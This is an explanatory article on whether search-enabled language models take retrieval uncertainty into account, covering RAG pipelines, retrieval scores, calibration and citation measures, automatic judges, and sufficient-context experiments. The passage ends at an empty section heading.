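# Do search-enabled language models take retrieval uncertainty into account when they answer?

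## From a search query to a cited answer

A search-enabled language model is an AI system that looks up web pages or documents before it answers a question, then writes its answer from what it found, usually with links to its sources. Chatbots that browse the web and company assistants that answer from internal files both work this way. Developers add search because a model's training stops at some date and doesn't cover private material. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey of the field by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), lists a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news among the things a model has had no chance to learn. Answering with retrieved text in the model's input is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

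The retriever picks the pages or passages. It may find a page with the answer, a page on the right topic that lacks the answer, pages that disagree, or nothing useful. *Retrieval uncertainty* is the likelihood that the retrieved material lacks the answer, or is wrong or contradictory. A reference librarian who found only a source that came close to answering the question would normally say so. Whether a language model does something similar depends first on what it receives from the search.

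### One question, step by step

Anthropic's documentation for its *Web search tool*, which gives Claude models access to the web, shows from start to finish how a model answers a question about when the American mathematician Claude Shannon was born.

The model first decides whether to search. According to Anthropic, Claude searches for information that is current or changing and answers questions about established facts directly. Direct answers draw on *model memory*, meaning what a model can answer from training alone, such as the capital of France.

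Before the search, the system has no retrieved evidence, so the only available signal concerns the model itself. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) built an early method around that signal in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*. Their system drafts the next sentence without any documents. If any token (a word or word fragment) in the draft has a probability below a set threshold, the system runs a search and rewrites the sentence with the results in its input. They relied on earlier findings that a low probability often indicates missing knowledge, but Tang and colleagues describe models as poor judges of what they know. The system adds the rewritten sentence to the answer without checking it against the threshold again, so it doesn't respond to doubt that remains after a bad search. Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata* describes a similar score, from 0 to 1, for how likely a Google search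 is to help with a prompt, which is also produced before there are any results.

The model then writes a search query, such as "claude shannon birth date" in Anthropic's example. A poor query harms every later step, often with nothing in the result list to show that the query was the cause. Jiang and colleagues describe a draft sentence that wrongly places Joe Biden at the University of Pennsylvania. Searching with that sentence may return pages that mislead the model further.

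The retriever then ranks the candidate passages. Keyword retrievers look for terms shared with the query and do badly when a page uses other words for the same thing. Embedding retrievers turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers and compare them, which handles paraphrase better. Many systems run both and merge the rankings, which Tang and colleagues call a robust default. Each method gives every candidate a *retrieval score*, which the retriever uses to order them. The system has more information about how its search went at this step than at any other, because it has a score for every candidate and can compare the first with the tenth.

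Little of this reaches the model. In the Shannon example, the search returns one result, with a web address, a title, the date of the site's last update and an encrypted copy of the content, which Anthropic's servers decrypt for the model. A search that matches nothing returns an empty list, whereas a failed search returns an error code. Newer versions of the tool let Claude write code that filters the results before they enter its input. This saves space but can remove a clue, because Claude may not see how much its code discarded.

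Search results often include only excerpts from each page. Tavily, a company that sells web search to developers of AI applications, returns up to three snippets of about 500 characters per page by default. Some models can then read the page itself. OpenAI documents separate actions for searching, opening a page and finding text within it. Developers can choose how much search text the model gets, and OpenAI limits the search window to 128,000 tokens.

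A retriever can correctly rank a page first for its topic, but the model may still not receive the answer when it fetches the page. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, which opens pages, does not support pages that JavaScript assembles in the browser. In one individual's tests, *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, fetching such a page returned little more than its title, a preview notice and a menu placeholder. Another fetch, limited to 5,000 tokens, ended before the body of a tutorial.

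The surviving passages go into the model's input, by default as ordinary text alongside the question. Jiang and colleagues put them before the question in rank order. This order indicates which passage matched best, but not whether it was a good match.

Claude then writes its answer. In the example, it says that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites his Wikipedia article. *Citation support*, meaning whether the cited page backs the claim attached to it, needs checking even in this simple case. The excerpt that accompanies the citation, which Anthropic limits to 150 characters, gives Shannon's dates and some of his professions but ends before any birthplace, so it supports the birth date but not the town. The full article may well name the town, but a reader has to open it to find out. OpenAI also separates the citations in an answer from the complete list of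 addresses the model consulted, which is often longer, so the visible links often omit some of the sources.

### Why a retrieval score is not a probability of being right

A retrieval score measures how well a passage matches a query. The search provider Tavily defines its score as the relevancy between the query and the retrieved snippet, and Exa (2025) defines its score as the similarity between the query and each result. The passage "visitors often ask where Claude Shannon was born" matches the query "where was Claude Shannon born" almost word for word but doesn't contain the answer.

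The scale is a further problem. For a score of 0.75 to be a probability, about three in four of the passages with that score would have to contain the answer, and ranking does not require this. Merged rankings show it most plainly. A common way to merge a keyword list and an embedding list, reciprocal rank fusion, scores each passage by its position in the two lists:

score = 1 / (k + keyword rank) + 1 / (k + embedding rank)

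Here k is a constant, often 60. A passage that ranks first in both lists scores 2/61, or about 0.033, whether or not it contains the answer, because the formula uses only positions. Commercial rankers may report scores that look more like probabilities. A worked example in OpenAI's *Using file search tool in the Responses API* shows scores of about 0.749 and 0.734 for two passages. These scores rank the passages but don't establish whether either one answers the question.

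Suppose, though, that a developer had tested a score against thousands of labelled cases and turned it into an honest probability that the retrieved text is sufficient, meaning that it contains enough information for a definite answer. The chance of a correct answer would still have two parts:

P(correct) = P(sufficient) × P(correct, given sufficient) + P(insufficient) × P(correct, given insufficient)

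Suppose, hypothetically, that the retrieved text is sufficient 60% of the time. If the model is right in 90% of those cases, and in 30% of the others because it has memorized the answer or guesses well, its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%. The improved score provides only the 60% figure. The other two depend on how well the model reads the text and what it has memorized, which the retriever cannot access.

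### Whether the score reaches the model

Developer documentation for the large hosted web-search tools gives little sign that the model receives a relevance score with each result. Anthropic lists four fields for each search result, and none is a score. OpenAI describes search actions, cited addresses and lists of sources, but no relevance score for web pages. This evidence covers only the documented interface. Anthropic encrypts the content it returns, so an outside developer cannot check exactly what the model reads.

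With models up to Gemini 2.0, Google Cloud gave developers a confidence score between 0 and 1 for whether a reference supported a particular claim. From Gemini 2.5 onwards, the list of scores is empty. The earlier scores applied to text the model had already written.

Exa removed scores from two of its three search types in July 2025, saying that its new system could no longer produce meaningful ones. Exa still returns results in ranked order. It later removed a separate set of scores for highlighted passages (*API Deprecation Notice*, 2026).

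Tavily still attaches a score to each result, but it sends the result to the developer's program, which controls what the model receives. In *community*, a code contribution to a framework for building AI agents, strangehelix (2025) pointed out that the framework's Tavily connector left the score out, and added it. Two products built on the same search service could therefore differ in whether the model receives the score, without their users noticing.

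Search over uploaded files makes its scores more visible. One of OpenAI's sample results has a score of 0.85, and developers can set a minimum score, though a high one may exclude useful passages, according to OpenAI's *Retrieval*. OpenAI's documented defaults for its file search tool are a minimum score of 0 and up to 20 passages of 800 tokens each. With these defaults, a weak match is included unless better matches fill the available places. Raising the minimum changes what the model reads, but it does not by itself inform the model that the search went poorly.

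### Three meanings of "conditioning on retrieval uncertainty"

Researchers and developers can mean different things when they claim that a model's behaviour depends on, or "conditions on", retrieval uncertainty. Suppose a user asks where Shannon was born and the search returns only an article about his 1948 paper on information theory.

- **The model receives a score.** The input contains a line such as "relevance: 0.41" next to the article. The model may or may not make any use of it.
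- **The model judges the evidence.** It reads the article and concludes that no birthplace appears there. It needs no score for this.
- **The model adjusts its claim.** The final answer is weaker, or missing, because of that conclusion.

A model can adjust its answer for uncertainty in several ways. It can *hedge*, giving an answer but marking it as uncertain, as in "Shannon was probably born in Michigan." It can *abstain* from giving a definite answer, as in "I could not find a source for his birthplace." It can also report a *stated confidence*, such as 80%. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so if it reports 80% on a hundred questions, it gets about eighty of them right.

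A model can judge its evidence correctly and still fail to adjust its claim. Many current models write working notes before they answer. A model could note that the article never mentions a birthplace, then still answer "Shannon was born in Petoskey, Michigan" and link to that same article. The notes and the answer are generated separately, and nothing in the pipeline forces them to agree. In the individual tests of Anthropic's fetch tool, Claude judged the evidence correctly when it identified that material was missing from the JavaScript page, but this doesn't show how firmly it would have answered a question about that material.

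Some systems separate judging the evidence from writing the answer. Tang and colleagues describe ReflectiveRAG, in which a small model assesses whether the retrieved material is sufficient and, if it is not, refines the query for another search. Whether that assessment also affects the wording of the answer, once the searching has to stop, is a separate design decision. To study both, an experimenter has to ask the model whether the passages suffice and separately examine what it writes.

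Cautious wording is also weak evidence that a model adjusts to the quality of its search, because a model can add "probably" to every answer regardless of how the search went. Good average calibration can hide the same failure. For example, a model might report 70% confidence on every question, but get 90% right when the search goes well and 50% right when it goes badly. If half of its searches go well, its average accuracy is 70%, so it looks perfectly calibrated even though its confidence is the same after good and bad searches.

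### What a good answer would do

The right behaviour depends on what the search found. The table shows four conditions for the question of where Shannon was born. He was born in Petoskey, Michigan, but grew up in Gaylord, so Gaylord is a realistic near miss.

| Evidence | What the search found | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | A reliable biography that gives Petoskey as his birthplace | Gives Petoskey plainly and cites the biography |
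| Related but insufficient | An article about his childhood in Gaylord that never gives a birthplace | Reports the childhood in Gaylord and adds that the article does not give a birthplace |
| Contradictory | One page that gives Petoskey and another that gives Gaylord | Reports the disagreement with both sources, and prefers one only for a stated reason |
| Absent | Pages about other people named Shannon, or an empty list | Reports that the search found no answer, then abstains or gives an answer from memory and labels it as such |

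These standards apply once the model stops searching. A *search agent*, a model that decides what to search and which pages to open, can often do better by searching again. Anthropic says a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and research that compares several things takes ten or more. Extra caution also deprives the user of information when the evidence is good. If a model has a reliable biography but answers "Shannon may have been born in Petoskey," the user can't tell that the birthplace is well supported.

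Absent evidence is a harder case than the table suggests, because the model may have learned the answer in training. If it answers "Petoskey" after a useless search, it is correct, and a rule that it must always abstain in such cases would make it less helpful. A test that grades only the final answer would also count this as a success, without showing that the retrieved pages contributed nothing. Tang and colleagues point out that such tests also cannot distinguish evidence the retriever never found from evidence the model received but did not use.

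A reasonable standard is that the model may answer from memory if it says it is doing so and does not attach an irrelevant link. How freely it may do this depends on the question and the product. A labelled answer from memory is defensible for a birthplace, which does not change. The model should abstain rather than answer from memory when asked for yesterday's share price, or when a company assistant is asked about the firm's own travel policy, since a plausible answer from general knowledge could be wrong for that firm. The abstention should say only what the search found, as in "I found no such rule in these files", because an empty result list does not show that the company has no such rule.

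## Measuring the gap between evidence and claims

Researchers use two kinds of measures to check whether a system meets these standards. The first compares the model's confidence with how often it is right, and the second compares the claims in an answer with the pages it cites. A system can score well on one and badly on the other. Neither shows whether the model takes the quality of its search results into account unless researchers also group the answers by what the search found.

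### Confidence against correctness

The most common measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, then compares the mean confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are correct. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a paper on confidence calibration, uses ten bins of equal width, the first running from 0 to 0.1 and the last from 0.9 to 1:

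ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

An ECE of 0 means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin. Some answers contain no usable confidence figure. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* counts these towards accuracy but leaves them out of the ECE, so the two results can be based on slightly different sets of answers.

The confidence figure may be a percentage that the model states, a probability computed from its tokens, or the agreement among several sampled answers. Hedges such as "probably" are harder to score because they have no fixed numerical value. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a hedged statement as a distribution of the probabilities that different readers might infer from it. The average can be used in a calibration measure, and the distribution's width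 shows how much readers would disagree.

A second measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on stated confidence in RAG systems, uses both measures because they detect different faults. A model that reports 99% when it is right and 98% when it is wrong has a perfect AUROC, but its wrong answers look almost certain. A model that gets 70% of questions right and reports 70% every time has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

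Researchers can also plot accuracy against *coverage*, the share of questions a system answers rather than declines. They set a confidence threshold, withhold every answer below it, and record how accuracy changes as the threshold rises. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) summarises the curve by the area under the error rate, where lower is better. Recalibrating that system's confidence cut its ECE from 0.325 to 0.164 but lowered the area only from 0.079 to 0.076. The recalibration method, isotonic regression, never reverses the order of two confidence scores, so it could correct the scores without much changing the order in which a rising threshold withholds answers.

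### One hundred answers, split by evidence

Suppose a system answers 100 questions, and someone has checked whether the retrieved text was sufficient for each one. The figures are invented.

| Evidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Insufficient | 40 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.22 |

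On average, the model is perfectly calibrated when the evidence is sufficient. The overall gap of 0.22 comes entirely from the 40 answers with insufficient evidence, rather than from general overconfidence. When the evidence goes from sufficient to insufficient, accuracy falls by 0.60 and confidence by only 0.05. A user who sees 85% instead of 90% has little reason to treat the answer differently.

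A developer could remove the overall gap without fixing this. Suppose, for simplicity, that every answer in a group has the same confidence. Subtracting 0.22 from every answer's confidence leaves the two groups at 0.68 and 0.63, still 0.05 apart. Both values fall in the same bin, and the ECE drops to 0. But the model is now underconfident by 0.22 when the evidence is good and overconfident by 0.33 when it is bad.

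AUROC doesn't reveal the problem either. In the same simplified case it is about 0.82, counting ties as half, which looks respectable. It would also be 0.82 if confidence fell to 0.30 on bad evidence, because AUROC depends only on how confidence orders the answers. Accuracy against coverage has the same limitation. A threshold between 0.85 and 0.90 would keep the 60 well-evidenced answers and raise accuracy to 90%, so the small drop in confidence is useful to a developer who knows where to set the threshold, but of little use to someone reading a single answer.

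The only way to test directly whether a model takes retrieval uncertainty into account is to compare its performance on good and bad evidence and see whether its confidence falls about as far as its accuracy. A score pooled across both kinds of evidence can look good for other reasons. For example, the model may lower its confidence on obscure topics regardless of what the search returned. Comparing questions that got good results with questions that got poor ones can also mislead if the second group was harder, so the cleanest test keeps the questions the same and changes the pages.

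The split also depends on whether the evidence is labelled by people or by an automatic classifier for sufficient context. If the labeller misclassified one in five answers in each group, accuracy would appear to fall by 0.35 instead of 0.60, and the model would look more sensitive to its evidence than it is. Errors on this scale are plausible. TREC, a series of search evaluations supported by the US standards agency NIST, asked five groups to label the relevance of passages automatically. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that the best entries agreed with human assessors at a rate of only 0.30 to 0.34. Relevance is a different judgement from sufficiency, but the result suggests that researchers should check an automatic split before trusting it.

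### Claims against cited pages

The second family of measures doesn't require a confidence figure. Its two standard measures come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. A reader judges support by asking whether it would be right to say "According to the cited pages, [statement]."

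A system might answer, "Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey. He grew up in Gaylord." The first sentence links to two pages, one that gives only the date and one that gives only the town. The second sentence has no links. Citation recall is 1/2 because the two pages together support the first sentence. Citation precision is 2/2 because Liu and colleagues count a partly supporting citation if the citations together support the whole statement and no single one does. A third link in the first sentence, to a page about a different Shannon, would leave recall unchanged and lower precision to 2/3. A system therefore can't score well on both measures by citing everything it found.

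Liu and colleagues applied these measures to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat in February and March 2023. They put 1,450 queries to each system, including past Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, and 34 trained annotators checked the answers. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (precision). Recall ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for perplexity.ai, and Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5%. Annotators nevertheless rated the answers about 4.5 out of 5 for both fluency and usefulness.

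In the audit, citation recall was 63.4% on Google questions with a short known answer and 44.3% on the essay questions, which usually have no direct answer online. Liu and colleagues suggest that systems make unsupported statements when the retrieved pages don't answer the question. This would fit a failure to adjust to poor evidence, but it remains a hypothesis because essay questions differ from factual ones in other ways too. Systems with higher citation precision also seemed less useful to annotators, with a correlation of −0.96 across only four systems. For example, when asked what drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat gave an irrelevant answer made up of accurate, correctly cited sentences about biological evolution.

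In the audit, NeevaAI declined 22.7% of the queries and the other three systems declined almost none, which makes their results hard to compare. Annotators left out statements about the system itself, so a sentence like "I could not find a source" would probably not count towards recall.

Liu and colleagues checked whole sentences, but one sentence can contain several claims, so current methods often split an answer into single claims before checking them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, describes three tools that do this. FActScore computes the share of an answer's individual facts that a reference source supports, SAFE checks facts with a search engine, and VeriScore first filters out statements that no source could settle. All three mainly test whether claims are true, while a citation check tests only whether the cited page supports the claim.

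That check has several stages, and a citation can fail at any of them. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a program extracts each claim with its citation, then tests whether the link works, whether the page is on the right topic and whether it supports the claim. As two models went from 2 to 150 tool calls per task, factual support fell by about 42% on average, but the scores for working links and relevant pages stayed stable, so checking links alone would have missed the decline. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models made up 3% to 13% of the URLs they cited, and argues that benchmarks overestimate reliability when they don't check that the URLs exist.

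When a citation fails, either the retriever or the model may be at fault. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates the two for agents that search for the paper a scientist cited in a given passage. Accuracy is the share of searches that find the paper, multiplied by the share of those in which the agent then chooses it. The test measures only whether the agent chose the same paper as the scientist, so a correct choice doesn't show that the paper supports the passage.

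### When the two families disagree

In the 100-answer example, suppose each answer makes one claim and cites the page the search returned. If the cited pages support only the 54 correct answers with sufficient evidence, citation recall is 54%, while accuracy is 66%. The other 12 correct answers came from model memory or luck, and they count as successes in calibration measures but as failures in citation measures.

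"Shannon was born in Petoskey" is a *true but unsupported* claim when it links to the article about his childhood in Gaylord, because the reader can't verify it from that article. Liu told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that it isn't clear how often models rely on retrieved text and how often they generate their own content. Citation measures don't fully settle this, because a model can answer from memory and then attach a page that happens to agree.

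The reverse error is a claim that is supported but false. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a test question about whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. The model initially chose the benchmark's correct answer, that only importing and selling gum are illegal. When the researchers told it that its sources conflicted and asked it to answer again, it switched to the wrong answer and cited several documents stating that chewing gum was illegal. A citation check would accept the new answer because those documents support it.

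A claim can also be correctly cited to a weak source. Suppose an anonymous forum post gives 1916 as Shannon's birth year, and an answer repeats the year and links to the post. The year is correct and the citation precision is perfect, but the post gives little reason to believe the claim. A careful system would search for a better source or mention where the date came from. Neither family of measures would lower this answer's score, because both ignore how reliable the source is.

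### Contradictory pages

Ordinary claim-checkers handle disagreement badly. Many treat all the retrieved documents as one body of evidence and accept a claim if any document supports it, so an answer can take one side of a dispute and still get full marks. ConflictScore, which Liu, Halfaker and colleagues designed for this case, keeps the documents separate. It splits the answer into claims and labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. Two scores follow:

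- **ConflictScore-Count** is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts.
- **ConflictScore-Ratio** is, for each claim, the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that either support or contradict it, averaged over all claims.

Lower is better on both measures. If two pages give Shannon's birthplace as Petoskey and one gives it as Gaylord, the claim "Shannon was born in Petoskey" counts as conflicted, with a ratio of 1/3. A page that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it, so the claim "most pages give Petoskey, but one gives Gaylord" has support from all three pages and no conflict. An answer therefore scores better if it reports the disagreement. The count alone would leave out claims that every page contradicts, because no page supports them, but the ratio includes them with a value of 1.

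With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeller, the method correctly classified 93.5% of 2,293 test cases as having a conflict or not. It missed about 10% of real conflicts and wrongly flagged about 2% of the cases without one. The developers examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to wrong labels in the test data.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues gave three models contradictory pages on 100 disputed topics and asked for short reports. About half the claims in the reports were conflicted, and instructions to hedge made little difference. With detailed rules on hedging and attribution, GPT-5.4-Mini's share of conflicted claims fell from 0.513 to 0.502, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.539 to 0.558. These scores can overstate overconfidence. A report that gives the findings of two sources in turn may be balanced, but the method can split it into two one-sided claims and count both as conflicted. The method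 also gives a conspiracy website the same weight as a reference work, so an answer that rightly leaves out a bad page can score worse for it.

### How reliable the automatic judges are

Human checking is slow, so most recent studies use a language model to judge whether a page supports a claim. Results vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a benchmark in which research agents' citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, while *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites an audit, DeepTRACE, in which it ranged from 40% to 80%. The systems, tasks and checking methods all differed, and the choice of judge alone can produce large differences.

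Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five automatic checkers on identical answers. The share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. Much of the difference came from strict checkers rejecting good citations. The strictest accepted only 25% of the claims that human annotators had marked as supported. When one checker flagged a citation as unsupported, another rated it supported 60% to 80% of the time.

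Comparisons with human judges give a mixed picture:

| Study | What the judges assessed | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | Support on three levels, GPT-4o | 56%, or 72% when humans saw its label first |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | Whether citations fully supported a claim | 69% |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Claim support, three judges | 80.4% to 95.0% |
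| *Verifiable by Construction* | Clinical claims against verbatim quotes | About 89% to 91% |
| *Verified Misguidance* | Five types of citation classification | Kappa of 0.788 to 0.879 |

Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The high figures in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) come from 70 pairs of a claim and a quotation, and a claim is easier to compare with a quotation than with a whole page. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) used 200 samples for each of its five classifications.

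The largest comparison found the lowest agreement between humans and a model. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports 6,742 human judgements, made without seeing GPT-4o's labels, on answers from 45 system submissions. Humans found no support in 35% of cases, and GPT-4o found none in 18%. In 15.1% of cases, GPT-4o judged a sentence partly supported where the human found no support. Agreement rose to 72% when assessors could see GPT-4o's label, which the researchers attribute partly to assessors accepting the label unless it was obviously wrong. Another person who rechecked 537 disagreements agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessor, who had sometimes overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o ranked the systems in much the same order as the humans did, so it is more dependable for comparing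 systems than for judging a single citation.

Leniency was also common in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), where the model gave the more lenient judgment in 85% of disagreements. But in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator accepted. GPT-4o, which was lenient in the TREC comparison, accepted only 46% of supported claims in one of Goo and colleagues' tests. Strictness evidently depends on the instructions and the material as well as the model.

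The most worrying errors for retrieval uncertainty involve pages that are on the right topic but don't contain the claim. Goo and colleagues set a checker's threshold to catch 90% of unsupported citations when the wrong passages were easy to spot. The same threshold caught only 37% on harder cases labelled by human annotators. A study that relies on such a checker could therefore miss many failures in the related-but-insufficient condition, where a model is most likely to have a plausible page to cite.

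Judges of abstention have a different weakness. They mistake hedging for abstention, which makes models look more cautious than they are. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), the automatic detector matched the human majority on 84 of 100 answers. Of the 16 errors, 13 were false abstentions (answers wrongly counted as abstentions), mostly because the detector gave too much weight to hedging language. Some of these answers discussed missing information at length but still ended with a definite conclusion. The judge in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also reached 84%, and 10 of its 16 errors were also false abstentions. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, reports only 4 disagreements in 200, but all 4 were false abstentions.

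An abstention rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the study classified hedged answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or adds caveats, and its judge was 88% accurate against human labels. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports 96.33% accuracy for its judge, using a similarly broad definition that its human annotators also followed. Under either definition, "Shannon was probably born in Gaylord" could count as an abstention, although it gives the user a wrong answer.

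## Experiments that change the evidence and record whether the model answers

An experimenter can skip the search and give the model its passages directly. The experimenter then knows exactly what text the model was given, and records whether it answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained. Two studies provide most of the evidence. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted benchmark questions by whether the accompanying text was enough to answer them. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) is the cleaner test because it gave models the same questions with different passages.

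### When text counts as sufficient

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) distinguishes relevant text from sufficient text. Its example is a question about which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the web's "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage on the usual causes of a 404 error is relevant, but a passage is sufficient only if it says the room was at CERN.

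Joren and colleagues define a question as having sufficient context if a plausible answer exists given the information in the text. "Plausible" means the right kind of answer, such as a location for a question about a birthplace. The answer may depend on several facts, but the text has to contain all of them. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't establish where Bob was born, but it would be enough if the text also said that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

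A live system could apply this definition before replying, because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. For the same reason, a page with a false answer can count as sufficient. The "insufficient" label covers retrieved text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, but not text that is simply wrong.

Joren and colleagues needed an automatic classifier to apply the definition at scale. To test candidates, they labelled 115 deliberately difficult cases by hand, many with text that mentioned the subject of the question without answering it. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93.0% of the labels when given instructions and one worked example, and 87.0% without the example. With so few cases, the true accuracy with the example could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

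They also tried a much cruder method, checking only whether the text contained the known correct answer. This matched 80.9% of the labels. About 13% of the texts that contained the answer were insufficient, for example because nothing connected the answer to the question. The check also missed about 24% of the sufficient texts. Pagadala and colleagues later built their evidence with a similar check, so these error rates matter for their results too.

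Joren and colleagues then ran the classifier on three common question-answering benchmarks. It rated the text insufficient for about 23% of questions in FreshQA, which pairs questions about current facts with hand-picked web pages. It did so for about 55% in Musique and 56% in HotpotQA, where many questions require combining facts from several passages. Raising the limit on the text from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens made almost no difference. Wrong answers on these benchmarks therefore often reflect missing information rather than a misreading of the text.

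### How models of 2024 responded

The results from the 115 hand-labelled cases are the most trustworthy because they don't depend on the classifier. The figures are percentages of the cases in each group.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
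| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 4.8 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 | 9.6 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 17.5 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 19.2 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 34.6 | 55.8 |

All five models abstained far more often when the text was insufficient, but still not often enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered half of these questions, and about four in five of those answers were wrong. GPT-4o was the only model that gave more correct answers than wrong ones. There were only 52 of these questions, so each one accounts for about two percentage points.

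According to the paper's introduction, models given insufficient text tend to answer wrongly more often than they abstain, especially on questions that need several steps. In the hand-labelled cases, all five models abstain more often than they answer wrongly. The result evidently depends a good deal on the questions.

Joren and colleagues report that on the three benchmarks, the larger models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the classifier had rated the text insufficient, although their detailed results include a lower figure, 33.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on FreshQA. They attribute most of these correct answers to model memory. GPT-4o, for example, answered 48.0% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with no retrieved text. But models still got some questions right with insufficient text after the researchers removed the ones the models could answer without any text.

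Some of these questions have yes or no answers, so a guess is right half the time. In others, the text provides one of the facts needed and the model can recall the rest. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so a model that remembers the roles can still answer. Classifier mistakes also account for some cases. A system that abstained whenever its text was insufficient would lose many correct answers.

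Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6% and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. They suggest that the presence of any text makes a model more confident. A model should abstain less when the search has found the answer, so the drop isn't a fault in itself. Rashtchian and Juan report a more worrying result, that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient text. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the first covers all the questions and the second covers only those for which the retrieved text was insufficient, which are probably harder.

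### Selective answering

Since insufficient text doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. The model answers as usual, and a separate filter decides whether the user sees the answer.

For proprietary models, the confidence comes from a prompt that asks for the two most likely answers and their probabilities. For open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether the answer was correct. A smaller model, FLAMe, labels the text as sufficient (1) or insufficient (0). A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several inputs into one probability, then estimates the risk of a wrong answer:

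log(P(wrong) / P(not wrong)) = a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency

The values of a, b and c come from graded past answers. The system withholds any answer whose risk is above a threshold, which a developer can set low for medical questions and high for creative work.

Adding the sufficiency label raised the share of the system's answers that were correct by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone. The largest gain, over 10%, was for Gemma on HotpotQA with a strict threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5% on HotpotQA when it answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma gained nothing on Musique, where the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero.

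These gains also show that the models' confidence only partly reflected whether their text was sufficient. If it had fully reflected this, the extra label would have added nothing.

Training a model to abstain worked less well. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Mistral 7B on 2,000 Musique examples, changing the answer to "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient text. Its abstention rate on Musique fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers alone had reduced abstention to zero, so the 400 changed examples offset only a small part of the drop caused by fine-tuning.

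### Later tests with altered passages

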